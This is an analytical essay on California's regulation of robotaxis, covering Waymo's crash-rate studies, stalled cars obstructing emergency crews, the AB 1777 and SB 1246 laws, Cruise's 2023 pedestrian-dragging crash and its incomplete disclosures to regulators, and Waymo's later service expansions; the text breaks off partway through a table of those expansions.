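IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, on a small sample. The San Francisco figure covers minor crashes as well as injury crashes, so it does not contradict Waymo's 90 percent figure. Human drivers in San Francisco may report fewer minor collisions to the police, which would make their crash rate look lower than it is. Until someone tests that, the claim that Waymo has fewer injury crashes in San Francisco is better supported than the claim that it has far fewer crashes of every kind.

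Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91 percent less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40 percent less often. The second figure bears on the old suspicion that robotaxis cause other drivers to run into them. Sudden braking by Waymo's cars may well have caused some of those crashes, but it did not make them more likely than human-driven cars to be hit from behind.

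Insurance claims are better evidence of fault. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims, which people bring against the party they hold responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for bodily injury than the general driving population. Compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims. This suggests that little of Waymo's advantage comes from comparing new cars with old ones.

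These studies are not fully independent of one another or of Waymo. IIHS relied on Waymo's mileage figures, and Waymo took part in the insurance research. But the studies use different records and define a crash differently, so a single error is unlikely to explain the large injury reduction in all of them.

### Disputes over the comparison

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers on the road, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right comparison for someone asking whether replacing today's driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries. A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison, and Waymo says no public data exist to make it across the full range of crashes.

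Critics have also pointed out that robotaxis often travel empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo, quoted by The Verge Today, replied that empty trips alone are unlikely to explain so large a reduction, because its figures include people outside the car. The airbag data support Waymo's reply. Its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag inflated were also 82 percent less frequent than the benchmark.

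The precision of a comparison between Waymo's injury-crash rate and the human rate depends mainly on how many crashes Waymo's cars have had and how far apart the two rates are. It hardly depends on how much Americans drive in total. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objects that Waymo's total mileage is a minute fraction of the 3.2 trillion miles Americans drove in 2023. This is a poor argument about injury crashes, but it has more force for deaths. Waymo says it still lacks the miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone, so it groups them with serious injuries.

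A low crash rate per mile also doesn't show whether people are driving more. At a conference covered by Streetsblog NYC (2026), one expert warned that robotaxis might lead people to take many more car trips, and the outlet noted that public transit is much safer than driving. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 percent to cancel out the benefit. That answer doesn't account for passengers who would otherwise have taken the bus.

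Whether Waymo reduces total injury crashes depends partly on how many of its miles replace human driving. If its injury-crash rate is 18 percent of the human rate, total injury crashes fall as long as more than 18 percent of its miles replace miles that people would have driven. San Francisco's 2023 filing cited research suggesting that 43 to 61 percent of ride-hailing trips were ones people would otherwise have made by transit, by bicycle or on foot, or not at all. If robotaxis follow the same pattern, 39 to 57 percent of their trips replace car trips. Empty miles between passengers lower the share of miles that replace human driving, but total injury crashes would probably still fall, though by less than the 82 percent difference between the two crash rates.

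### What an average leaves out

The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison, and its benchmark also excludes freeways. The figure is of little use in judging how safely Waymo's cars drive on freeways, because freeways have fewer pedestrians and intersections but much higher speeds.

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) said that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech quoted by Autonomous Vehicle International, argues that a meaningful assessment has to account for region, type of road and time of day. Waymo's current benchmark adjusts for location but not for time of day, because its data on human mileage are annual averages.

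Rare situations are even harder to assess. If one mile in 10,000 ran through a particular kind of road closure, the fleet would have covered about 27,000 miles of such closures in 271 million miles. Having no injury crashes there would rule out only rates above about 110 per million miles, many times the human average for ordinary streets. A fleet could handle these closures badly for years with almost no effect on its overall injury-crash rate.

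Crash records are also slow to show whether a software update has made the cars less safe. Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions, and recent versions account for most of the total because the fleet has grown. Suppose an update doubled the injury-crash rate from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Waymo would need about 13 million miles on the new version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change with a standard test. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week could drive that far in weeks, but by then the update would have caused about nine additional injury crashes. Detecting a doubling in serious-injury crashes the same way would take around 800 million miles.

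Waymo says that before releasing a new version, it decides whether the version is safe enough through its safety case and tests that include simulation. It does not claim that its crash data are enough to decide this. A regulator considering a new type of road or a major software change has to rely on similar evidence, because no crash record will exist until the cars are driving on that road or with that software.

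## Blocked streets and emergency scenes

A robotaxi that stops in front of a bus or a fire engine can do harm without a crash, and injury-crash rates do not capture that harm. In 2023 the Commission declined San Francisco's request to use this harm as a basis for limiting how fast Cruise and Waymo grew. Since then, California has required companies to report stopped cars and answer emergency crews quickly, and from July 2028 they will have to send someone at once to deal with a car that is in the way. Approval of a larger service still does not depend on how often a company's cars block the street.

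### Why a driverless car stops in the road

A driverless car may stop because a part has failed or it has met conditions outside its operational design domain. Companies must explain to the DMV how their cars will then get out of moving traffic, but only "to the extent practicable". A car with a faulty sensor may be safer stopping where it is than crossing a lane to reach the curb.

A working car may also stop because its software needs advice from a person. The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* distinguishes two kinds of remote staff. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new task while the software drives. A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car. Under the 2026 rules, both must be able to immobilize the car, follow instructions from emergency crews and make the car move as an official directs.

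If remote help fails, the company sends someone to drive the car away or have it towed. Police officers and firefighters can also move a car themselves if it has an override system for someone on the scene, but this can be slow. In August 2025, a self-driving car got stuck near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from Senator Dave Cortese's office.

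Waymo told the Commission in August 2023 that its average response time for 58 retrievals over six months was ten minutes. If that time covers the whole stop, the 58 cars blocked the road for a total of less than ten hours. But San Francisco pointed out that Waymo had not explained whether it measured from when the car stopped or from when it decided to send someone. The total also leaves out cars that remote staff got moving again, however long that took.

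### What the city recorded in 2022 and 2023

Between May 29 and December 31, 2022, people called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by self-driving cars in San Francisco, or about three a week. According to the city's protest, which the CPUC summarized in its Cruise resolution, the "large majority" involved Cruise cars. Many of the stops were on busy downtown streets, transit routes, bike routes and the streets where the city records the most serious injuries. The city feared that drivers would swerve around the stopped cars or run into them.

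These calls are a poor measure of how often the cars stopped. People call 911 only about stops they notice and consider serious, so the true number was probably higher. More people are around to call on busy streets, which may partly explain why the calls were concentrated downtown. Waymo's lower number also doesn't show that it drove better than Cruise, since it may just have driven less.

The city's wider log, which also included reports from its own staff and transit operators, recorded almost 600 incidents between June 2022 and June 2023, rising sharply from March 2023. It covered erratic driving and traffic violations as well as stops, and some of the stops blocked buses and light-rail trains. The city also reported that Waymo's cars had failed to obey people directing traffic and had driven into construction zones where city employees were working.

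The fire department's reports were fewer but more serious. Its staff had filed 18 written reports of interference by the end of May 2023 and 55 by August 7. Part of that increase may have come from firefighters learning to write such incidents down. The reports described several kinds of trouble:

- Cars blocked fire station entrances, so dispatchers had to send crews from farther away.
- Cars stood in the way of fire engines, which had to back out or drive around the block.
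- Cars hit or nearly hit firefighters and their equipment, and some drove over fire hoses.
- Cars drove into emergency scenes unpredictably, and firefighters had to turn from their work to deal with them.

Firefighters also had trouble getting the cars to move. They could phone the company or try to talk to its remote staff through the car's window. Darius Luttropp, the department's deputy chief of operations, told the Commission that firefighters do not usually carry phones on emergency calls, because the phones would get wet or end up in hazardous places. Each company also had its own contact procedure. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson said that a fire can double in size in a minute, and that some cars had interfered with a scene for 30 minutes while remote staff made suggestions.

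### Whether blocked streets should limit a permit

The best argument against limiting a permit because of these incidents is that nobody had a comparable count for human drivers. They also double-park, have breakdowns and fail to make way for fire engines. Without knowing how often this happens per mile, a regulator cannot tell whether replacing human drivers with robotaxis makes the problem worse. A cap on the fleet would also give up some of the crash reduction that robotaxis may bring, and fewer injuries might justify a few hours of blocked road.

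But a firefighter can get a human driver to move with a shout or a wave. In 2023 the same firefighter might have had to find a phone number and explain the scene to somebody who was not there. The delay can also harm people without a crash. If a heart attack patient dies because a stopped robotaxi held up the ambulance, the death won't appear in the robotaxi's crash record, and a regulator that looks only at crashes would miss it.

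The Commission wrote in the Cruise resolution that minor incidents and near misses "may be important leading indicators", which a regulator could use to act before something serious happened. It approved the service anyway, citing Cruise's written procedures for unplanned stops and plan for dealing with police and fire crews.

The case is stronger for requiring companies to shorten the stops and make their cars easier to move. A well-staffed telephone line or a local retrieval crew costs the company money but doesn't take safe cars off the road, so the benefit of fewer crashes is no reason to forgo either. A fleet limit makes sense when a company cannot meet those requirements with the cars it already has.

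### From reports to duties

The state's first step was to improve its data. In 2024 the Commission adopted reporting rules in decision D.24-11-002, so it no longer had to rely on reports from people who happened to see a stalled car. San Francisco had asked in 2023 that any new data be presumed public, but the public received only heavily redacted reports.

The legislature went further with AB 1777, which the governor approved on September 27, 2024, according to the legislative tracker Plural (2024). Its main provisions took effect in July 2026, along with the DMV rules that implement them. A company must staff a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever its driverless cars are on public roads, and answer calls within 30 seconds. Each car must also have a two-way voice link that connects a nearby official to remote staff within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know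 the situation around the car and be able to immobilize it, let the official move it or make it move as directed.

An emergency official can also message the company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to instruct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, but the streets do not have to be clear by then. After some commenters objected that its draft went beyond AB 1777, the California DMV narrowed its definition to cover only the instruction to the fleet. The distinction matters most for a car that has already stalled, because it may receive the instruction but be unable to follow it.

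San Francisco wanted companies' growth to depend on their performance, and one clause of AB 1777 comes close to requiring this. The DMV may not renew or reinstate a permit, or approve an expansion of the operational design domain, unless the company certifies that it fully complies with the duties on telephone lines, voice links and override access. But the company certifies its own compliance, and the law does not specify how many late answers would make the certificate false.

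AB 1777 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance for traffic violations. An officer can leave the notice in the car with the registration and insurance papers, and the company must send it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer has marked it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets out these steps.

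The notice carries no fine. Under the statute, reprinted in FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025), the notice does not create a presumption that the car is unsafe, and the company may dispute it. Critics quoted by the trucking magazine Land Line objected that AB 1777 does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice or fails to pass one on. Assemblymember Phil Ting, who wrote the law, replied that with enough data the DMV could track safety better and adjust permits. A permit change could affect a company far more than a traffic fine, but only if the DMV notices a pattern and acts on it.

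The DMV also collects its own data on stopped cars by requiring companies with deployment permits to report their mileage and immobilizations every quarter. The first reports were due on September 30, 2026. The DMV can use them to calculate how many times per mile a company's cars get stuck, which nobody outside the companies could do in 2023. But like the companies' retrieval figures from 2023, these reports leave out a car that blocks a fire engine for five minutes and then drives off by itself.

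### The power cut of December 2025

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stalled, disrupting traffic and transit. Senator Dave Cortese's office wrote that about 1,500 cars stalled and that emergency responders who tried to reach self-driving car companies reportedly waited up to 53 minutes. Both figures need some caution because they come from a press release for a bill on the subject. The office also did not explain how long a car had to stand still to count as stalled.

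Waymo later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests for confirmation. There were too few staff to keep up, so some cars waited in the road for an answer, as they were designed to do.

Such a shortage can appear suddenly. If 1,000 cars each need one minute of help an hour, 17 remote assistants can just about keep up. If a power cut means each car needs a minute of help every five minutes, the company needs 200 assistants, and with fewer the queue keeps growing. An average rate of stops per mile, measured in ordinary weeks, would not reveal this risk. It would also understate the harm, because the stalls happen at once, when the signals are dark and emergency crews are busiest.

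Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and would now adapt them to its larger fleet. It began an update to give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections with less delay. It also promised better emergency procedures. The update deals with the cause of this failure, but another event that leads many cars to request confirmation at once, such as an earthquake or a large evacuation, could produce the same queue.

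State agencies responded to the outage mostly with questions. Commission staff waited for Waymo's answer before approving its expansion in August 2026, so the outage had some effect on a permit decision, but it did not lead the Commission to limit the fleet.

The duties that began in July 2026 would have applied to part of what went wrong. A 53-minute wait far exceeds the 30 seconds that the law now allows. But a quick answer on the emergency line helps only if the person who answers can get the car moving, and on December 20 the company was short of remote help. The DMV's 2026 rules require a company to describe how it decides how many remote assistants to have available, but they do not set a minimum number.

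### SB 1246 and the duty to send someone

Until SB 1246, companies had no legal duty to send anyone to a car that had crashed or was blocking the road, according to *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), an article from Cal Cities, the association of California's cities. Local crews could have to deal with the car themselves. Senator Dave Cortese's bill passed the Assembly by 65 votes to 11 and the Senate by 28 to 7, and the governor signed it on September 30, 2026. It takes effect on July 1, 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reprints the final text.

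The law requires a company to dispatch a "local incident technician" immediately when it learns that one of its cars is immobilized, is obstructing traffic or needs help on the scene. The company must do the same when an emergency official or a 911 center asks. The technician must have the authority and ability to move the car by hand or have it towed. Traffic and parking enforcement staff will count as emergency officials for this purpose, so a city parking officer will be able to call for a technician when a robotaxi blocks a bus.

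The law also covers failures like the one in December 2025. If a shared system failure immobilizes a substantial number of cars and may create a traffic hazard, the company must immediately tell local authorities where the affected cars are and what condition they are in. It must send technicians to any cars that remote staff cannot recover. It must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions it expects to need at once.

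That last duty has two weaknesses. The company works out the peak from its own planning, so a company that doesn't foresee a citywide power cut will plan for too few sessions. The law also excuses slow remote responses when wider telecommunications failures cut the cars' cellular connection. Such failures may well accompany a long power cut or an earthquake, when the city would most need a quick response.

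City attorneys and county counsels will be able to sue for civil penalties, which go to the local government that brings the case. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to dispatch technicians or notify local authorities as required, and up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes. The court must consider how serious the obstruction was and whether it was a repeated problem, and it may consider causes beyond the company's reasonable control.

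The 30 minutes start when an official asks for a technician, not when the car stops. If an official spends 53 minutes trying to get through, a court may have to decide when the official made the request. Thirty minutes is also a long time to wait at a fire. In 2022, five Cruise cars blocked a bus on Mission Street for at least 13 minutes. Even if they had blocked an ambulance for 13 minutes, Cruise would not have risked the larger penalty, and it would have risked the smaller one only if it had failed to dispatch a technician immediately.

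Earlier versions of the bill were much stricter. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a draft that required a company to remove a car from a traffic lane, bus lane or crosswalk within five minutes if the car could still drive, or within 30 minutes if it needed field staff or a tow truck. The deadlines applied even when there was no emergency. The California Assembly Transportation Committee was still considering them in June 2026, but the final law leaves them out.

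The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposed the bill's fixed requirements in *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*. It criticized a draft rule that technicians had to arrive within ten minutes regardless of geography or traffic, and another that required at least one remote worker for every three cars. These objections were reasonable, because ten minutes may be easy downtown and impossible on a rural highway, and the right number of remote staff depends on how often the cars need help. The final law drops both rules and requires the DMV to write guidelines on arrival times by July 2028, taking into account location, traffic, the seriousness of the incident and the size of the local fleet. The objections were weaker for the five-minute limit on moving a car that can still drive, because nobody has to travel to move it.

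### How much of the city's request is now law

San Francisco has got more of what it asked for on data and emergency response than on the pace of growth. The table compares the city's main requests from January 2023 with the rules at the end of 2026.

| Request in 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monthly reports of driverless miles | Quarterly reports to the DMV |
| Monthly reports of every unplanned stop in a traffic lane | Commission reports that cover stopped vehicles, and quarterly DMV reports of cars that needed a person to drive or retrieve them |
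| Public access to the reports | Heavy redactions in the Commission's reports; DMV summaries for each company from July 2028 |
| At least 30 days to study the data before an expansion | Not required |
| No paid service downtown or at peak hours until the company has shown it can operate there | Not required |
| Fleet growth in steps | Not required |

The summaries planned for 2028 may be the most useful of these gains. SB 1246 requires companies to keep records of immobilizations, obstructions, requests from emergency officials and technicians' response times, so the records should include many of the short blockages that the DMV's current reports miss. Because the DMV must publish the summaries by company, a city will be able to compare two fleets without first having to overcome objections about confidentiality.

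The emergency lines, keep-out messages and technicians address much of what San Francisco's fire officials told the Commission in August 2023, though they were not among the conditions the city set out that January. The city still lacks the local emergency plans and joint exercises that its transport agency asked for after the power cut.

No state rule sets a rate of blocked lanes or delayed fire engines per mile above which a company cannot expand. San Francisco's 2023 proposal did not set one either. The county's 2025 framework sets one for emergency crews, but it has no legal force. In SB 1246, the legislature found that neither the DMV nor the Commission is responsible for balancing "the full range of public interests" that robotaxis affect, but it did not assign that responsibility to anyone.

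The DMV's newer test of unreasonable risk covers "exacerbating injury" as well as accidents, deaths and injuries. A robotaxi that delays an ambulance can make an injury worse without touching anyone, so the wording seems broad enough for the DMV to refuse or restrict a permit solely because robotaxis block emergency crews. The test probably doesn't cover blocking a bus and making its passengers late for work.

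## The suspension of Cruise

One defense of the August 2023 approvals is that either agency could later suspend an unsafe company. The DMV suspended Cruise on October 24, less than eleven weeks after the vote. Whether the suspension supports that defense depends partly on how the DMV learned what Cruise's car had done, because Cruise held most of the evidence.

### A smaller fleet in August

On August 17, a week after the vote, a driverless Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire truck that was responding to an emergency. The passenger went to the hospital. Cruise said that its car had a green light and braked, but that the truck's path was harder to predict because it had moved into the oncoming lane to get around a red light.

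The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the agency investigated. The cut came quickly because Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night.

By early October the DMV and Cruise were discussing growth again. The DMV's director, Steve Gordon, had arranged to visit Cruise's offices on October 3 to talk about a larger fleet in San Francisco. This detail comes from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired that month. Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with the Commission.

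### The crash of October 2

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman in a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets, in downtown San Francisco. She had entered the crosswalk against the signal and paused in the Nissan's lane. The impact threw her in front of an empty Cruise car in the next lane, and the Nissan's driver fled. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

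The Cruise car probably could not have avoided hitting her. Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to find the technical cause, calculated that she landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. To stop in time, the car would have had to start braking the instant she landed. It began braking a quarter of a second before impact and was still going 18.6 miles per hour when it hit her. Human drivers typically need more than a second to react even to a hazard they expect.

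Exponent found one failure before the impact. The software tracked the woman and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that collision when planning the Cruise car's path.

The dragging is much harder to excuse. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

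### Why the car drove on

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or moved it out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the collision seemed. In this case, the software registered a side impact and started what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road before it halts. If the software had registered a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop instead.

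The software estimated where the impact had occurred from its record of nearby objects' positions just before it. The car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car when she was in front of it.

A mapping error made this worse. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, where the maneuver should have ended. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the spot, and the car moved off again after less than a tenth of a second. It stopped for good only when its left rear wheel, beside the woman's legs, turned at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Employees said Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, told them the next day that Cruise had programmed its cars to look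 for a place to pull over for up to 100 feet or a full block.

The car dragged her because its software was wrong about where she was. The software had also lost track of her as a pedestrian before the impact, but Exponent found that this did not affect what the car did afterward, because the collision system treated every object other than a vehicle as if it were a person. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and Cruise redacted much of the technical detail from the published version, so outsiders cannot fully check the analysis.

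Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A rate of one per 100 million miles looks optimistic, because Cruise's cars had driven only a little over 5 million miles in total and would have had about a 5 percent chance of such a collision by then.

The estimate also supports the city's argument about fleet size. At the pace of early 2023, Cruise's San Francisco fleet would have taken more than two years to drive 10 million miles. A fleet of 3,000 cars, a size Vogt thought the city could handle, would have taken about a month if each car drove 100 miles a day.

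### What Cruise told officials

A Cruise engineer worked out from the data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. on October 3. More than 100 people attended a 6 a.m. meeting where this was discussed. By 6:30, Cruise staff had a 45-second video from nine cameras that showed the whole event. They then briefed officials throughout the day.

| Officials, October 3 | What happened at the briefing | When they got or saw the full video |
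|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office, morning | Cruise played the video over a poor connection and did not mention the dragging | At the briefing, perhaps not clearly |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Cruise paused the video at the impact and did not mention the dragging | Later that day |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about the video | October 13 |
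| The Commission, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | Cruise did not mention the dragging; the two sides disagree about whether it offered the video | October 19 |
| City transport, police and fire agencies, 3:30 p.m. | Cruise played the video several times and confirmed the movement when asked | At the briefing |

The DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Several Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the full video but that it froze or went blank in places. One employee agreed with the DMV. An examination of the presenter's computer did not settle which account was right. Even if Cruise played the full video, its staff knew that the connection was bad and did not explain what the DMV might have missed.

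The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency, which it did not name. It may have been a city agency, since a fire department official had noticed the movement that afternoon and asked about it. *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, citing Aaron Peskin, the president of the city's Board of Supervisors.

On October 10 the DMV asked for the full footage. Three days later Cruise showed the agency a longer recording that left out the camera angles showing the dragging most clearly. DMV staff insisted on the nine-camera version, and Cruise uploaded it that day.

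Cruise was less open with the press. On the morning of October 3, its leaders discussed correcting their public statement and decided against it. For hours afterward, its communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman.

### The order of October 24

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment permit on two legal grounds. The first was that the cars were not safe for the public. The attempt to pull over had increased the risk of further injury, and the DMV inferred that Cruise's cars might not respond safely after other collisions with pedestrians. The second was that Cruise had misrepresented safety information on October 3 by leaving out the attempt to pull over. The DMV said this omission kept it from judging the cars' safety effectively and in time.

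In a companion order, the California DMV (2023) also suspended Cruise's permit for driverless testing. Without that order, Cruise might have kept the same cars on the same streets and stopped charging for rides. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

Both suspensions took effect immediately. Cruise could ask for a hearing, but the cars had to stay off the road until then. According to the California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the suspensions had no set length, and Cruise would get its permits back only after it met the agency's requirements. These included an analysis of the crash, evidence that Cruise had tested its changes, and an explanation of why it had not shared complete data at first.

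The California Public Utilities Commission's authorization for driverless rides depended on the DMV permit, so Cruise lost that authorization too, without a vote of the commissioners. The Commission noted in its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) that it could keep Cruise's passenger service suspended even after the DMV lifted its order.

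### The Commission's penalty

That ruling, which Commissioner Shiroma and Judge Robert Mason signed on December 1, required Cruise to show why the Commission should not punish it. They alleged that Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days, from October 3 until it sent the video on October 19. They also objected to an October 24 blog post in which Cruise said it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators. Under the Commission's rules, a company can mislead the agency by leaving out an essential fact, even unintentionally.

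Cruise offered to pay $75,000, supply more data and settle the matter through mediation. In the California Public Utilities Commission's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024), Mason refused mediation because Cruise was the only party and had no one to negotiate with. He also asked why Cruise should not pay $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. At a hearing on February 6, Cruise's president immediately raised the offer to that amount, according to the Bay Area news site Local News Matters. Mason was unimpressed by the offer of data, most of which Cruise would have had to hand over on request.

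San Francisco opposed the settlement. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) wanted the Commission to establish the facts itself, because the record relied heavily on two reports that Cruise had paid for. It also pointed out that the settlement did not say when and how a company must hand over complete video and audio after a crash, or whether the public could see the new data. The point about video was the city's best, because a rule requiring Cruise to promptly send every regulator the original file would have prevented the argument over the October 3 screen-sharing.

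The Commission approved the $112,500 penalty in June 2024 and declined to order an independent investigation (SFist, 2024). Claims Journal (2024) described the amount as the maximum the Commission could impose, which is true under the charter-party carrier provision the Commission used. Shiroma and Mason had also cited a section that allows up to $100,000 per offense, although it is written for public utilities.

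The 15-day count was a little harsh, since the Commission had given Cruise until October 19 to answer its written questions. But Cruise could have corrected its first account with a phone call on any of those days. Even its written answer of October 19 described the car's attempt to pull over without saying that a woman was under it, so the Commission's staff had to learn that from the video.

### The federal cases

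NHTSA requires companies to report serious crashes involving self-driving cars within a day, and to update those reports. Cruise's first report left out the dragging, although NHTSA acknowledged that the company had sent it the full video earlier that day. Ten days later, the paralegal Cruise had put in charge of the second report wrote that there was nothing new. None of Cruise's reports to NHTSA described the dragging until early November, after the DMV had suspended the company's permits.

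In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. It also had to report regularly on its operations and meet the agency every quarter, according to Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024). ABC7 News reported that the agreement would last two years, with an option for a third, and that Cruise had to submit a plan for better crash reporting.

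The Justice Department had opened its own investigation by January 2024. That November, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets the government's conditions.

The three fines add up to about $2.1 million. Cruise lost about that much every eight hours in the second quarter of 2023. SFist reported that Cruise's settlement with the injured woman was $8 million. Losing its permits punished Cruise far more than any fine, and it gives other companies a much better reason to be frank with the DMV.

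### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that omitted the Nissan, and nobody was in charge of ensuring every agency got the same facts. Staff planned to play the video and wait for questions, and some of those who briefed officials had not watched it.

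The firm found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to deceive regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave the full video to NHTSA and showed it to the city on October 3, which would make little sense if the company was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV. But staff may have chosen to keep quiet when the DMV failed to notice it. One employee recalled a colleague who attended the DMV meeting saying afterward that "we're kind of lucky they didn't ask".

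The investigation had limits. The firm conducted it for its clients, Cruise and General Motors, and did not interview the regulators who said that Cruise had misled them. Cruise's later admission in the criminal case also makes the firm's conclusion harder to accept, at least about the report to NHTSA.

### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide on October 26, 2023, and a week later recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems. Cruise said the updated software would have kept the car in place on October 2. Vogt resigned in November. General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off almost a quarter of its nearly 4,000 employees, according to Fortune (2024).

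Cruise had fixed the software within a month of the crash but did not get its driverless service back. When the Commission approved the penalty in June 2024, it kept Cruise's passenger permit suspended and gave no date for reinstating it, according to NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties*. On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding robotaxis and move Cruise's engineers to driver-assistance systems for private cars. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Those reasons are plausible, since Cruise had been losing more than $2 billion a year. But after fourteen months without driverless service in California, Cruise was also in a much weaker position to compete.

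### Whether the power to suspend was enough

Once the DMV decided on the suspension, it took every driverless Cruise car off California's roads in a day, without first going to court or holding a hearing. It also overruled Cruise's decision to keep driving. On October 3, Cruise's engineers and safety staff had asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, but Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars.

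The three-week delay probably added little danger. At the pace of early 2023, Cruise's San Francisco fleet would have driven about 230,000 miles between the crash and the suspension. Based on Cruise's estimate of how often the fault could recur, the chance of another such collision over that distance was at most about 2 percent.

Cruise's silence explains only part of the delay. The DMV waited ten days for the full video and then took eleven more to act. NHTSA had the video on October 3 but did not open its investigation until October 16. The city's police, fire and transport officials understood what had happened within a day of the crash, but they had no power over the permits.

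Still, the DMV relied on a company's account of its own crash, and that account left out the most important fact, that the car had dragged the woman. Senior Cruise staff had worried about showing the video to San Francisco's transport agency for fear it might leak. If they had withheld it from the city, the DMV might have learned of the dragging much later. Bystanders had seen the woman under the car, but only Cruise had the data that explained why the car had moved. If a fault is less visible, there may be no second agency to alert the DMV.

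A narrower approval in August might not have prevented the injury. Before the vote, Cruise could already run its cars downtown at that hour if it charged no fares, so the same crash could have happened if the commissioners had voted no or adopted San Francisco's plan, which limited only paid rides. A small trial might not have exposed such a rare fault, although a smaller fleet would have had fewer chances to hurt someone before anyone found the fault.

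The power to suspend can therefore protect the public from a second injury of the same kind, but it does little to prevent the first. That is a serious weakness when a regulator approves a large fleet without first asking how its cars behave after they hit someone. Suspension is also a blunt remedy, because it stops all of a company's driverless cars until the DMV is satisfied. The DMV's smaller step in August needed Cruise's consent, and the agency's rules did not specify targeted restrictions until 2026.

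## Waymo's expansion and the freeway restriction

In 2023 the Commission refused to require paid driverless service to expand in steps. Defenders of that choice could argue that the state could still act if something went wrong. Since that decision, Waymo has added territory three times. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California but still allowed them on city streets.

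### Three enlargements

The August 2023 approval covered San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. For each later expansion, Waymo first had the DMV widen its operational design domain (ODD). It then sent the Commission a revised Passenger Safety Plan in a Tier 2 advice letter, which staff can approve without a vote.

| DMV approval | Commission approval | What Waymo could add to its paid driverless service | Protests |
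|---|---|---|---|
| January 11, 2024 | March 1, 2024 (staff); June 20, 2024 (commissioners) | Parts of the Los Angeles area, more of the San Francisco Peninsula, freeways | 5 |
| March 17, 2025 | May 19, 2025 (staff) | More of the Peninsula, San José | None |
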